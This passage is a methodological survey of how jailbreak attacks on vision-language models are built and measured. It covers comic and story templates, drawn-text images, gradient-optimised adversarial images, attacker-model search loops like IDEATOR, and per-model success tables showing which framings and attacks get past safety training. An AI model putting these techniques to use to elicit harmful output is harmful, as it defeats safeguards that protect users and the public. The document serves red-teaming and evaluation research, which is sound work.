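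Tan and colleagues chose more natural combinations for ComicJailbreak (March 2026), their set of three-panel comics. They designed five layouts to match what the requests asked for: an article, a speech, a set of instructions, a social media message and a piece of code. A layout passed review only if the first two panels told a coherent story and contained nothing specific to any request, and if the third had a clear blank space for the text. A language model then shortened each request to fit the space, and people rejected versions that changed its meaning.

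Pairing requests only with layouts that suit them naturally produces an uneven set. ComicJailbreak has 1,167 items made from 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, although 300 requests in five layouts would make 1,500. Every request fits the article and message layouts, but only 87 fit the code layout.

The published success rates for the code layout seem to use all 200 harmful requests as the denominator, since they are multiples of half a percentage point. If so, the rate could not exceed 43.5% even if every code comic worked, and part of the layout's apparent weakness would come from requests that have no code comic. Testers should compare layouts only on requests that appear in all of them.

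### Making the images

To make their images, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the key phrase of each question. They generated a picture from the phrase, drew the phrase as text, and combined the two. They then rewrote the typed question so it referred to the image instead of including the phrase.

Most of the effect came from the drawn words. On the eight clearly harmful scenarios, generated pictures raised attack success by about 5 points over plain text, while drawn phrases raised it by about 44. Adding a picture to the drawn phrase raised it by another 0.4 points. The cause is still unclear, because the drawn versions both put the phrase in the image and remove it from the typed question.

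An image made from a single phrase can also lose much of the request's meaning. Ying and colleagues therefore had a language model write a full description of the scene, generated an image from it, and asked a multimodal model to describe the result. If the two descriptions didn't match, the program revised the image and tried again. This catches images that don't fit the request, but it only confirms that one model can interpret the images that pass.

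Generated images may also look different from the photographs that users upload. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* uses pictures from the web and adds pencil-sketch and pixel-art versions. People removed poor images, mismatched image-question pairs and pairs that had lost the original request, leaving 400 pairs.

### Crossing the factors

MMJailBench uses a crossed design, which combines every option for one factor with every option for the others. Each framing therefore appears in 2,720 inputs, with the same requests, pictures and carriers. If story framings succeed more often than code framings, the difference cannot come from easier requests or more persuasive pictures.

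A small example with the paper aeroplane request shows what this allows. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Typed | Drawn in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 10% | 10% |
| Story | 50% | 30% |

On average, the story raises success from 10% to 40%, and drawing the text lowers it from 30% to 20%. The two factors also show an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Drawing the text lowers success only when there is a story. A tester who compared only the typed plain wording with the drawn story would see a 20-point increase and could not tell how much each change contributed.

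Testers cannot directly attribute a failure in this way when the input comes from an automated search, because the search may change the wording, the picture and the carrier together and keep whatever works. Its successful inputs have no matched versions that differ in only one respect. The tester can change one part of a successful input at a time, but the search selected that input because it had worked, so almost any change will tend to lower its success rate.

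The crossed design of MMJailBench revealed large differences between wordings. The averages below come from the per-model results that Wang and colleagues published for 16 models:

| Framing | Average of 16 models | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 64.4% | 88.4% | 54.9% | 10.0% |
| Structured document | 60.0% | 57.1% | 47.2% | 32.1% |
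| Academic analysis | 57.3% | 74.4% | 35.6% | 5.4% |
| Code | 37.4% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Safety purpose | 31.7% | 43.1% | 19.6% | 3.3% |
| System role | 23.0% | 0.1% | 50.5% | 0.0% |

A test with only the system-role template would have rated InternVL3-8B as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the story template, InternVL3-8B complied almost nine times as often. The story was the strongest framing for eight models, the structured document for five and the academic analysis for three, so no single template would have found the worst case for every model. Each model's overall average therefore depends on the mix of framings.

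The picture mattered less than the wording. Compared with no image, an authorisation document raised success by 12.96 points, an identity credential by 10.47 and a picture of a dangerous situation by 8.45. The control images had much smaller effects. Random noise added 0.76 points and a nature photograph 0.72, less than a blank image did. Most of a picture's effect therefore seems to come from its meaning.

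The ranking of the relevant pictures is less certain. In the full run, their averages differed by less than 3 points. The authorisation document was the strongest picture for only half of the models, and it was the weakest for Gemini 3 Flash.

Typed instructions beat drawn ones in all 18 harm scenarios, by 5.8 to 12.5 points, so their higher average is not due to a few unusual topics.

A crossed design can only attribute differences to the options it contains. Each framing in MMJailBench has one template, so the "story" result describes one way of writing a story. Testing several templates per framing would show whether the result holds more widely. Comparing the effects of different factors is also risky. Wang and colleagues call wording the dominant source of variation, but success varied even more between individual requests, by up to 95 points on one model. That comparison is biased against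 wording, because the range over 272 requests will usually be wider than the range over six templates.

The number of inputs grows with every added option. Wang and colleagues needed 261,120 responses to test 16 models. They also drew a sample of 1,500 inputs that kept the proportions of domains, framings, pictures and carriers. Success rates on this sample differed from those on the full set by 0.79 points on average and 3.53 at most. The sample is therefore enough for most routine checks of overall safety, but comparisons within a single category need more inputs.

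### When a model cannot read the image

Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can look safe because it misreads an image. Some models failed to recognise drawn text, and others described the picture instead of following the instruction. IDEFICS, an open model, looked safe mainly because its answers were unrelated to the questions. The team therefore reported a refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. A model that recognises harmful requests should have a high refusal rate and a low success rate, while a model that misreads them will have low rates for both.

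Wang and colleagues went further and had the judge mark every response that misunderstood the input. They then left these out of the denominator:

conditional ASR = successes / (all responses − misunderstood responses)

Models misunderstood only 0.37% of the typed inputs and 4.14% of the drawn ones, so the correction barely changes the gap between typed and drawn text. Even if every misunderstood drawn input had succeeded, the success rate for drawn text would have been 44.73%, below the 50.70% for typed text.

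The correction is rough because it depends on how accurately the judge identifies misunderstandings. In a comparison with human experts, GPT-5 was right in 96.3% of cases, and its 3.7% error rate is almost as large as the share of drawn inputs it marked as misunderstood. When testers exclude the drawn version of a request, they should also exclude the typed version so that both rates cover the same requests.

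Testers can check this more directly by putting harmless instructions into the same layout. If a model cannot explain how to fold a paper aeroplane when the question appears as drawn text, its failure to answer a harmful question in that layout isn't evidence that the model is safe. The tester can then make the text larger or report that the layout doesn't work on that model. The uncorrected success rate is still worth publishing because it shows what an attacker would get from the model in its current state.

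### When the text gives the harm away

A multimodal test may also fail to test the image. If a picture of a weapon comes with a typed question that names the weapon and the crime, a model can refuse without using the picture. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this visual leakage, and says an image-text pair leaks if a safety judge rates it as unsafe and gives the same verdict from the text alone.

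They measured this on four datasets with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe:

| Dataset | Image and text unsafe | Text alone also unsafe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (FigStep's questions) | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40 points |
| JailbreakV, undisguised requests | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36 points |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91 points |
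| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27 points |

The image made a difference in fewer than 1% of the pairs. But a judge that mostly ignores images would produce the same pattern, so the measurement needs other evidence to support it. The SafeBench result also applies to pairs whose typed text repeats the request, whereas FigStep itself keeps the typed text neutral.

Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence from training. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to refuse harmful requests, using either text examples alone or images and text together. Text-only training raised the share of safe responses on VLSafe from 25.3% to 99.6%, and the best multimodal method raised it to 99.9%. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score on VLSafe without learning anything about dangerous images.

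Hu and colleagues then built a set of 2,241 pairs without this weakness. They started with harmful questions and matching images or image descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote each question so that it sounded harmless alone, and a filter removed versions that still revealed the harm or lost the original meaning. A program generated the missing images and checked them against the descriptions. Finally, GPT-4o and the researchers removed pairs that did not match or were not harmful. In the aeroplane example, "Explain how to fold a paper aeroplane" would become "How do I make one of these?" next to a picture of the plane.

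On the new set, text-only training was no longer enough. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave safe responses to 14.0% of the pairs after text-only training and to 35.5% after the best multimodal training. Among the models without this training, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%.

Hu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it ignored the danger in the picture, even when the typed question was neutral, so these low figures do not mean that models complied with that many explicit harmful requests. The figures measure whether a model notices a risk, which is a different skill from refusing a disguised request. Rewriting a question to sound harmless can also make the image-question pair actually harmless, so people need to check again that the pair is harmful. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) avoids automatic rewriting by having people design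 its unsafe cases by hand, following the rule that the image and the text must each be harmless alone and unsafe together.

Leakage is acceptable in a test of whether context weakens a refusal. In the typed half of MMJailBench, for example, the text states the request openly and the picture supplies a context, such as an authorisation document.

To find out whether an image contributes anything, testers can run the same items without it. If the image carries part of the request, they need to describe its content in words. Tan and colleagues rewrote their comics as text-only stories and tried them on three small open models. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one layout:

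| Model | Request without a story | Story as text | Story as a comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the effect came from the story. The comic format clearly helped on Llama 3.2 Vision, made little difference on Qwen2.5-VL and was slightly weaker than text on Gemma 3. Without the text version for comparison, a tester might have blamed the image for a weakness that also exists in text.

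### Adding harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A benchmark therefore needs harmless requests, on the same topics and in the same templates, to distinguish indiscriminate refusal from good judgement.

Tan and colleagues included 100 of these harmless requests in their test of 20 models. The models refused between 5% and 34% of them in plain text, and up to 49% when the text was placed over an unrelated picture. Comics usually lowered the refusal rate. Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 28% of the harmless requests in plain text but no more than 5% in any comic layout. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 5% in plain text to between 17% and 67%, depending on the layout. The comics seem to have made it more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests.

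GPT-5 mini refused 25% of the harmless requests in at least one layout, the highest rate among the 20 models, and two models refused none in any layout. These rates are approximate because a program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first sentence. A helpful answer that opens with one of these phrases would count as a refusal.

Harmless requests are especially important for testing defences. Tan and colleagues found that two defences, AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense, greatly reduced the success of comics on most models. But on five models they raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80 percentage points. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a short safety instruction cut the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B from 77% to 16%. MM-SafetyBench has no matching harmless requests, so we can't tell from this result alone how many ordinary questions the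 model would also have refused.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) tests models on 1,960 pairs, half showing a safe situation and half an unsafe one. The score is the share of pairs that the model handles correctly, so a model that treats every situation as dangerous gets 50%, the same as one that treats every situation as safe.

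## Generating attacks automatically

An automated attack adapts to each target model, so its success rate depends on the quality of the search as well as the safety of the model. A low rate is hard to interpret because it may result from either a safe model or a weak search.

### The search loop

In an automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes an input, observes the target model's response, scores it and revises the input. For the paper aeroplane request, the program might start with a picture of a classroom and a question about a craft lesson. If the model refuses, the program might try a museum display instead. If the model then describes the first two folds, the program keeps the museum display and changes only the question.

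*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar four-step loop behind most attacks that adapt to their target, including those by people who refine prompts by hand. The attacks differ mainly in how they score each attempt, which may be by the probability of a chosen reply, a judge model's rating or a person's impression.

The tester has to settle several details before the search starts, because each can change the success rate. One is whether the attacker has access to the model's weights, its word probabilities or only the text it produces.

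The query budget needs a clear unit. GCG, the gradient search for text, usually runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, which makes 256,000 queries for one short string. A report of "500 steps" could therefore mean 500 queries or several hundred times as many. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) also counts the resources used to choose which attack to run next. Its scheduler chooses from a fixed library of attacks, based on the results for earlier requests. The order of the requests can then affect the result, so testers should fix or randomise it.

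A stopping rule determines when the program gives up on a request or accepts a success. Stopping at the first success takes fewer queries than running every search to the end, but it gives the judge fewer responses to check.

Many attacks also use helper models to write text, draw images or rate replies. If the tester updates a helper after testing one target, the next target faces a different attacker.

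The judge used during an automated search should differ from the one that scores the final result, because the search can favor attacks that exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had the attacker model rate replies during the search. A separate classifier then judged all the responses, up to 25 per request. With that many tries, the choice of judge during the search made no difference to the success rate. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also uses a different measure of success at test time from the reward used in training.

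Feedback from a judge is also a form of access. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) provide the attacker with scores and checklists from an automatic evaluator, and note that a real attacker would not ordinarily have these.

### Gradient search over pixels

An attacker with the model's weights can choose a reply and adjust the image until the model is likely to produce it. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and y the chosen reply. The search tries to solve

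minimise −log p(y | x′), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here p(y | x′) is the probability that the model replies with y when it sees x′. The program minimises the *negative log-likelihood* of y, which is about 6.9 if the reply has a probability of 0.1%, 0.7 if it has a probability of 50%, and 0 if it is certain. Because a model writes one token at a time, the program adds up this value for each token of y, given the tokens before it.

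At each step, the program computes how every pixel value affects the loss and changes the pixels slightly to reduce it. If a value moves outside the allowed range, the program sets it to the nearest limit. This method is called projected gradient descent.

The bound ε limits how far each colour value in the image may change. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 steps. A small bound keeps the change hard to see, which matters if someone else has to pass the image on. A user who jailbreaks a model directly has nobody to hide the change from and can do without a bound.

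The chosen reply can be much shorter than a full harmful answer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimised for only the opening of the reply, because they had found that a model that starts with harmful text continues in the same way. Their images made all the open multimodal models they tested produce chosen toxic phrases every time. This is strong evidence that pixels can control a model's output, but a toxic phrase is easier to elicit than a set of correct instructions.

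Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for one image that would work with many requests. They used 66 derogatory sentences as the chosen replies and minimised the total loss over all of them. They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions, collected ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4, and read the replies themselves. MiniGPT-4 is an open model from 2023, so the success rates are now history:

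| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, bound 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, bound 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, bound 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
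| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The optimised images raised attack success in every category, even though the 66 sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes. The images made the model more likely to produce harmful text in general.

Raising the bound from 32/255 to 64/255 sometimes lowered the success rate, from 87.3% to 81.3% for violence and from 73.3% to 53.3% for hostility to humanity. A perfect search for harmful replies would never do worse with the larger bound, because it allows every image that the smaller one does. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the figures in the last column are consistent with just three instructions with ten replies each. The search also minimised the loss on the 66 sentences, which is only a stand-in for success on other requests.

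For comparison, Qi and colleagues optimised a string of 32 text tokens with the same loss. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and did worse than the unbounded image in all four categories. For violence and crime, it succeeded less often than an ordinary image. They warn that better text searches may narrow the gap.

### Revision by another model

Without the weights, an attacker can use a second model to read the target's replies and rewrite the input. The objective is now the judge's score:

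maximise J(r), where r is the target model's reply to input x

The search covers only inputs that the attacker model can generate, but the replies can guide it. For example, if a refusal mentions a particular word, the attacker model can try changing that word.

The result depends heavily on the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues ran four text attacks of this kind on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 requests. More capable attackers succeeded more often. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models were harder to break than expected from their scores, so safety training matters too.

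The study covers only text, and only models released by early 2025, but it suggests a problem for any benchmark with a fixed attacker model. As new target models become more capable, attack success rates may fall simply because the attacker has not improved with them, even though a stronger attacker might still break them.

Developers can also train the attacker by rewarding it for inputs that work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) uses self-play, in which an attacker trains against a defender. The attacker is meant to find varied attacks and to work on new models and in new settings without special preparation. Its attacks must also be valid, meaning that they change only what a real attacker could control. If a trained attacker keeps learning during testing, later targets face a stronger opponent, so testers should freeze it before comparing models.

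### Evolutionary and multi-agent search

An evolutionary search keeps a collection of attacks, varies the most successful ones and drops the rest. It can work on single inputs or on general strategies, such as presenting a request as part of a comic.

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) searches for strategies for attacking multimodal models by dividing the work among several models. One proposes strategies and chooses whether to refine an old one or try something new. Another turns each strategy into an image and a question, and a third checks that the result follows the strategy. A fourth sorts the failures into refusals and replies that were not harmful enough. A strategy's score is its success rate on a sample of 50 requests, so the search aims for attacks that work on many requests instead of one.

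The program tries up to 15 strategies and refines each input up to five times. On 500 requests from FigStep, it succeeded 89.48% of the time on average across 12 models, with 87.6% on GPT-4o and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates include the requests that guided the search. Those requests are only a tenth of the total, so they can't have raised the rates much, but a cleaner test would leave them out.

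The check on each image helps keep testers from crediting a strategy with a success that came from an unrelated picture. Developers can also learn more from named strategies than from a pattern of altered pixels, because people can read the strategies and turn them into new templates.

### IDEATOR as a measuring instrument

*IDEATOR* (2024), which Wang, Li and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses a multimodal model to guide a search for attacks. The search needs only the target model's replies. The attacker model writes a question and a description of an image, and a diffusion model generates the image. The target model receives the question and image and replies. The attacker model then uses the reply and the previous image to explain what went wrong and write a new question and description. It keeps the history of earlier attempts, but each attempt starts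 a new conversation with the target.

The program runs several streams of attempts for each request. Each stream starts from scratch, and each later round builds on the previous reply. The main test used seven streams of three rounds, allowing up to 21 attempts per request. The 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 was both the attacker and the target. People read the replies and counted a success only if the harmful content was relevant and usable.

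The search succeeded for 94% of 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful text requests, with an average of 5.34 queries. The same model answered 35% of the requests without an attack, so the search added 59 percentage points.

The average of 5.34 attempts covers only successful attacks. If the six failures each used all 21 attempts, the average over all 100 requests is about 6.3. The published procedure does not stop early, so the 5.34 figure seems to count attempts up to the first success. An attacker who could not recognise a success would need more attempts.

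Wang, Li and colleagues also varied the number of streams and rounds:

| Rounds in each stream | 1 stream | 3 streams | 5 streams | 7 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

A single attempt by the search succeeded for 45% of the requests, only 10 percentage points more than with no attack. MM-SafetyBench, the template method, reached 66% on the same requests, so the search's lead comes from repeated attempts.

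The table also allows a rough test of whether feedback from the target's replies helped the attack. Three attempts in one stream, with feedback, succeeded for 68% of the requests, compared with 64% for three separate attempts without feedback. Nine attempts with feedback, in three streams of three, succeeded for 80%, while seven without feedback succeeded for 85%. With 100 requests, these differences may be due to chance, but there is little sign that feedback was better than starting again. A useful control would be to send the plain request 21 times.

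Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the attack separately. The images alone succeeded for 85% of the requests and the text alone for 86%, too close to rank them. Using both gave the 94%.

### How VLJailbreakBench was made from the search

Wang, Li and colleagues then used the search to build VLJailbreakBench, a fixed test set. They worked with experts from the humanities and social sciences to define 12 safety topics with 46 subcategories. Google's Gemini wrote 920 requests, 20 for each subcategory, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 removed the harmless ones, leaving 916.

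The set has two levels of difficulty, base and challenge. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5, with up to ten attempts per request. For the challenge set, Gemini 1.5 Pro started the attacks on GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refined them, with up to nine attempts. The team kept one successful attack per request for the base set and three for the challenge set, choosing at random when more succeeded. That should make 3,664 items, but the published total is 3,654.

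They sent the challenge set to 11 models, using the versions available in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judged the replies:

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 72.21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.44% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71.40% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 68.70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.94% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 55.25% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 50.22% |
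| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 47.95% |
| GPT-4o | 46.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.65% |

Commercial models were not consistently safer than open ones. Attacks succeeded more often on all three Gemini models than on either Llama model. But the way the team made the set affects the ranking. GPT-4o Mini came out worst, on attacks the team had selected because they worked on that model. More than a quarter of them still failed on GPT-4o Mini when the team sent them again, perhaps because replies vary or because the judge used a different standard.

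Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refined the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the targets. A judge from another developer and a sample of human labels would show whether this overlap affected its score as a target. The low attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows only that attacks found on GPT-4o Mini seldom worked on it.

### Why fixed attacks overstate the strength of defences

The difference between a saved attack and a new search matters most when testers evaluate a defence. Developers often design a defence around known attacks, or train a model on examples of them. If they then test it on similar examples, the attack success rate may be close to zero, but a real attacker would notice that the old attacks fail and try something else.

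Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for text models and for agents that use tools. For each defence, they chose the attack most likely to beat it and adapted that attack to the defence. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or people. The team checked successes by hand to exclude attacks that had only fooled the judge. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

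This is convincing evidence that near-zero success rates for fixed attacks can be badly misleading. It doesn't show how much computing power is needed to break a defence, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of it. The results also don't rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks.

In an example with images, Qi and colleagues used a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model restore it. On a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, their strongest optimised image produced toxic replies 67.2% of the time. DiffPure reduced this to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary image.

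The defence seems to have removed the effect, but the attackers had optimised the image without the defence in place. Qi and colleagues warn that an attack adapted to DiffPure might still work. To find out, a tester would have to include the cleaning step in the search loop, so that the program optimises the image the model will receive.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search fails on all 100 requests in a random sample, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%. This limit applies only to the same search with the same budget. The search may have failed because the model is robust, the attacker is too weak, a helper model refused to take part, or the program has a bug.

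The quickest way to check the attack program for a bug is to run a positive control, a test that should succeed. The tester runs the unchanged program on a model known to have weak safety training. If the program fails there too, its failure on the real target is little evidence that the target resists the attack.

The control model must also be able to follow the attack. Li, Li and Shao report that MML, an attack that disguises requests by transforming images, succeeded 97.8% of the time on GPT-4o and never on the older open models LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. The older models are hardly safer than GPT-4o, but they probably could not undo the disguise. Testers can check whether a model can undo it by sending a harmless request in the same disguise, as they can for drawn text.

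For a gradient search, the tester should also check the loss. If it barely falls, the search is probably failing. If it falls a long way but the replies stay harmless, the chosen reply is a poor proxy for success. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks for such problems and used them to find and fix faults in earlier evaluations.

A program with no bugs may still be too weak to find attacks that exist. Carlini and colleagues tested for this using problems with known solutions. They tried huge numbers of short inputs on GPT-2, an early text model, until they found some that made it produce a rare next word. They then tested whether two established text attacks could find any input with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the problems and the other 3.1%. Even when the attacks could change ten times as many tokens,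 they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The same attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna, a model with safety training, but these results showed that those failures were not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that such a test could have revealed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that other researchers later broke. A tester could build a harmless version of the test for a multimodal model by telling the model to refuse questions about paper aeroplanes unless the picture contains a red kite. A good search should find that exception.

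The tester should also plot success against the query budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final rate underestimates what a patient attacker could achieve. In the IDEATOR test, going from 14 attempts to 21 raised success only from 92% to 94%, so a much larger budget would have added little. Shen and colleagues found a much steeper rise on six recent text models, though they used only seven requests. Success was around 29% to 36% when they confined the attack to its early phases and 97.6% when they allowed the later ones, so a tester who stopped early would have greatly underestimated the attack.

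A flat curve can also mean that the attacker model can no longer generate new kinds of attacks. Repeating the search with a more capable model or a different type of attack helps rule this out.

Helper models can also fail because many have safety training of their own. If the attacker model refuses to write an attack, the target isn't tested, but the program may still record a failed attempt. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attacker models for this reason, and Wang, Li and colleagues chose a permissive model. A tester who can't do either should save every helper output and count refusals separately from failed attacks. The tester should also split these counts by harm category, since a helper that refuses mainly weapons requests would make the target look safest on weapons. An image generator may replace a forbidden scene with a bland one, so the tester should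 look at a sample of the pictures.

If a search passes all these checks and still fails to jailbreak the model, the model is probably robust to that search, but people may still succeed. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

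## Running both kinds of attack on the same models

Suppose one paper reports that a handwritten template succeeds 60% of the time, and another reports that an automated search succeeds 80% of the time. If the models, requests and judges also differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the attacks. A few teams have avoided this problem by running both kinds of attack on the same models, with the same requests and judge.

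*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early large comparison that dealt mainly with text, ran 18 attack methods, including a set of jailbreaks written by people, on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack also did badly on at least one model. In its smaller set of tests with images, gradient-optimised images often succeeded, while requests written out inside an image seldom did. Later tests of multimodal models often reuse HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests, which are plain text, so any image in those tests comes from the attack.

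### The OpenRT comparison

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with 37 attack methods and reports tests of 20 models on the HarmBench requests. Ten of the models faced 26 text attacks and nine image attacks, and the other ten faced only the text attacks. The paper gives no success rates for the remaining two methods, which are gradient searches that need a model's weights.

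DeepSeek-V3.2 writes and revises inputs for the attacks that need a helper model, and Imagen 4 Fast generates the images. GPT-4o-mini scores the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counts as a success. Under this strict threshold, a reply with clearly harmful content that stops short of full compliance scores 4 and counts as a failure. The paper reports no check of the judge against human labels.

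Five of the methods show how differently the attacks performed. The last column is the average of the published rates for all ten multimodal models:

| Attack | Kind | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Template, drawn text | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Template, generated picture | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
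| IDEATOR | Search, text and picture | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| MML | Fixed image transformation | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Search, text only | 0.5% | 12.0% | 73.5% | 27.5% |

(OpenRT lists the MM-SafetyBench attack as "QueryRelevant".)

IDEATOR beat FigStep and MM-SafetyBench on all ten models. Even on Claude Haiku 4.5, where its lead was smallest, it succeeded on 34 of the 200 requests, compared with three for FigStep and four for MM-SafetyBench. Some of IDEATOR's lead may come from extra tries, but the paper does not list how many tries each method had.

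### Are fixed attacks becoming useless?

Wang and colleagues conclude from results like these that adaptive attacks now dominate and that static templates are increasingly ineffective. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench fit this conclusion well, but MML, which uses a fixed image transformation, does not. On Claude Haiku 4.5, MML was the most successful of the 35 methods with published results, narrowly ahead of EvoSynth, a search in which several models develop attack programs together. MML also beat IDEATOR on five of the ten multimodal models, though by less than four percentage points on four of those five.

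Rainbow Teaming is an exception in the other direction, because it searches automatically for varied attacks but succeeded on only one of the 200 requests with GPT-5.2. MML did better than Rainbow Teaming on nine of the ten models. Whether an attack searches or follows a fixed recipe is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular model.

The word "increasingly" also describes a change over time, which a single round of tests can't establish. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in OpenRT is two successive OpenAI models:

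| Attack | Kind | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | Fixed image transformation | 68.0% | 4.5% |
| FlipAttack | Fixed text transformation | 68.5% | 13.5% |
| Mousetrap | Nested text puzzles | 71.0% | 97.5% |
| IDEATOR | Search, text and picture | 73.0% | 31.5% |
| PAIR | Search, text only | 72.5% | 38.5% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-agent search, text only | 95.5% | 75.5% |
| EvoSynth | Multi-agent search, text only | 100.0% | 99.0% |

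The two fixed transformations lost most of their success and the searches lost less, which partly supports the conclusion. But Mousetrap, which hides a request in layers of obfuscation, became more successful. OpenRT's paper acknowledges that such methods can still work on many models without a multi-agent search.

The two best-known image templates from 2023, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, rarely work on the three recent models in the first table. Other fixed attacks can still work very well, perhaps until a developer trains a model to resist them. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with only FigStep and MM-SafetyBench would have revealed almost no problems, although MML succeeded on three quarters of the requests.

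### What an average over attacks hides

OpenRT ranks models by their average attack success rate over all 35 methods, which is 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.94% for GPT-5.2 and 33.34% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These averages depend heavily on which attacks are included. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 11 of the methods completely, including Mousetrap, and this pulls its average far below MML's 75.0% success rate against it. An attacker who knew about MML would succeed much more often against Claude Haiku 4.5 than against GPT-5.2, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lower average.

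An average also gives several versions of one idea more weight than a single unusual attack. For example, the collection includes three methods from the AutoDAN family and several that encode or rearrange text. Adding a few more encodings that Claude Haiku 4.5 resists would make the model look safer even though it hadn't changed.

Averages for multimodal and text-only models aren't comparable, because the text-only models weren't tested with the nine image attacks. Across the ten multimodal models, the published rates average 39.0% for image attacks and 44.9% for text attacks. OpenRT's paper says that images often get past safety training that works on text. MML on Claude Haiku 4.5 is a clear example, but image attacks were not stronger in general.

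### What the searches cost

Wang and colleagues also recorded the number of calls and tokens that each attack used against GPT-5.2. The figures appear to be totals for all 200 requests. The cheapest methods used under 200,000 tokens, or 1,000 per request, which is about right for one prompt and one reply. On that reading, dividing the total by the number of successes gives the cost of each one:

| Attack | Calls | Tokens | Success rate | Tokens per success |
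|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 9,705 | 9.44 million | 11.0% | 429,000 |
| DrAttack | 3,224 | 6.75 million | 32.0% | 105,000 |
| Crescendo | 1,161 | 6.11 million | 32.5% | 94,000 |
| AutoDAN | 9,406 | 5.14 million | 2.0% | 1,285,000 |
| FlipAttack | not stated | under 0.2 million | 13.5% | under 7,500 |

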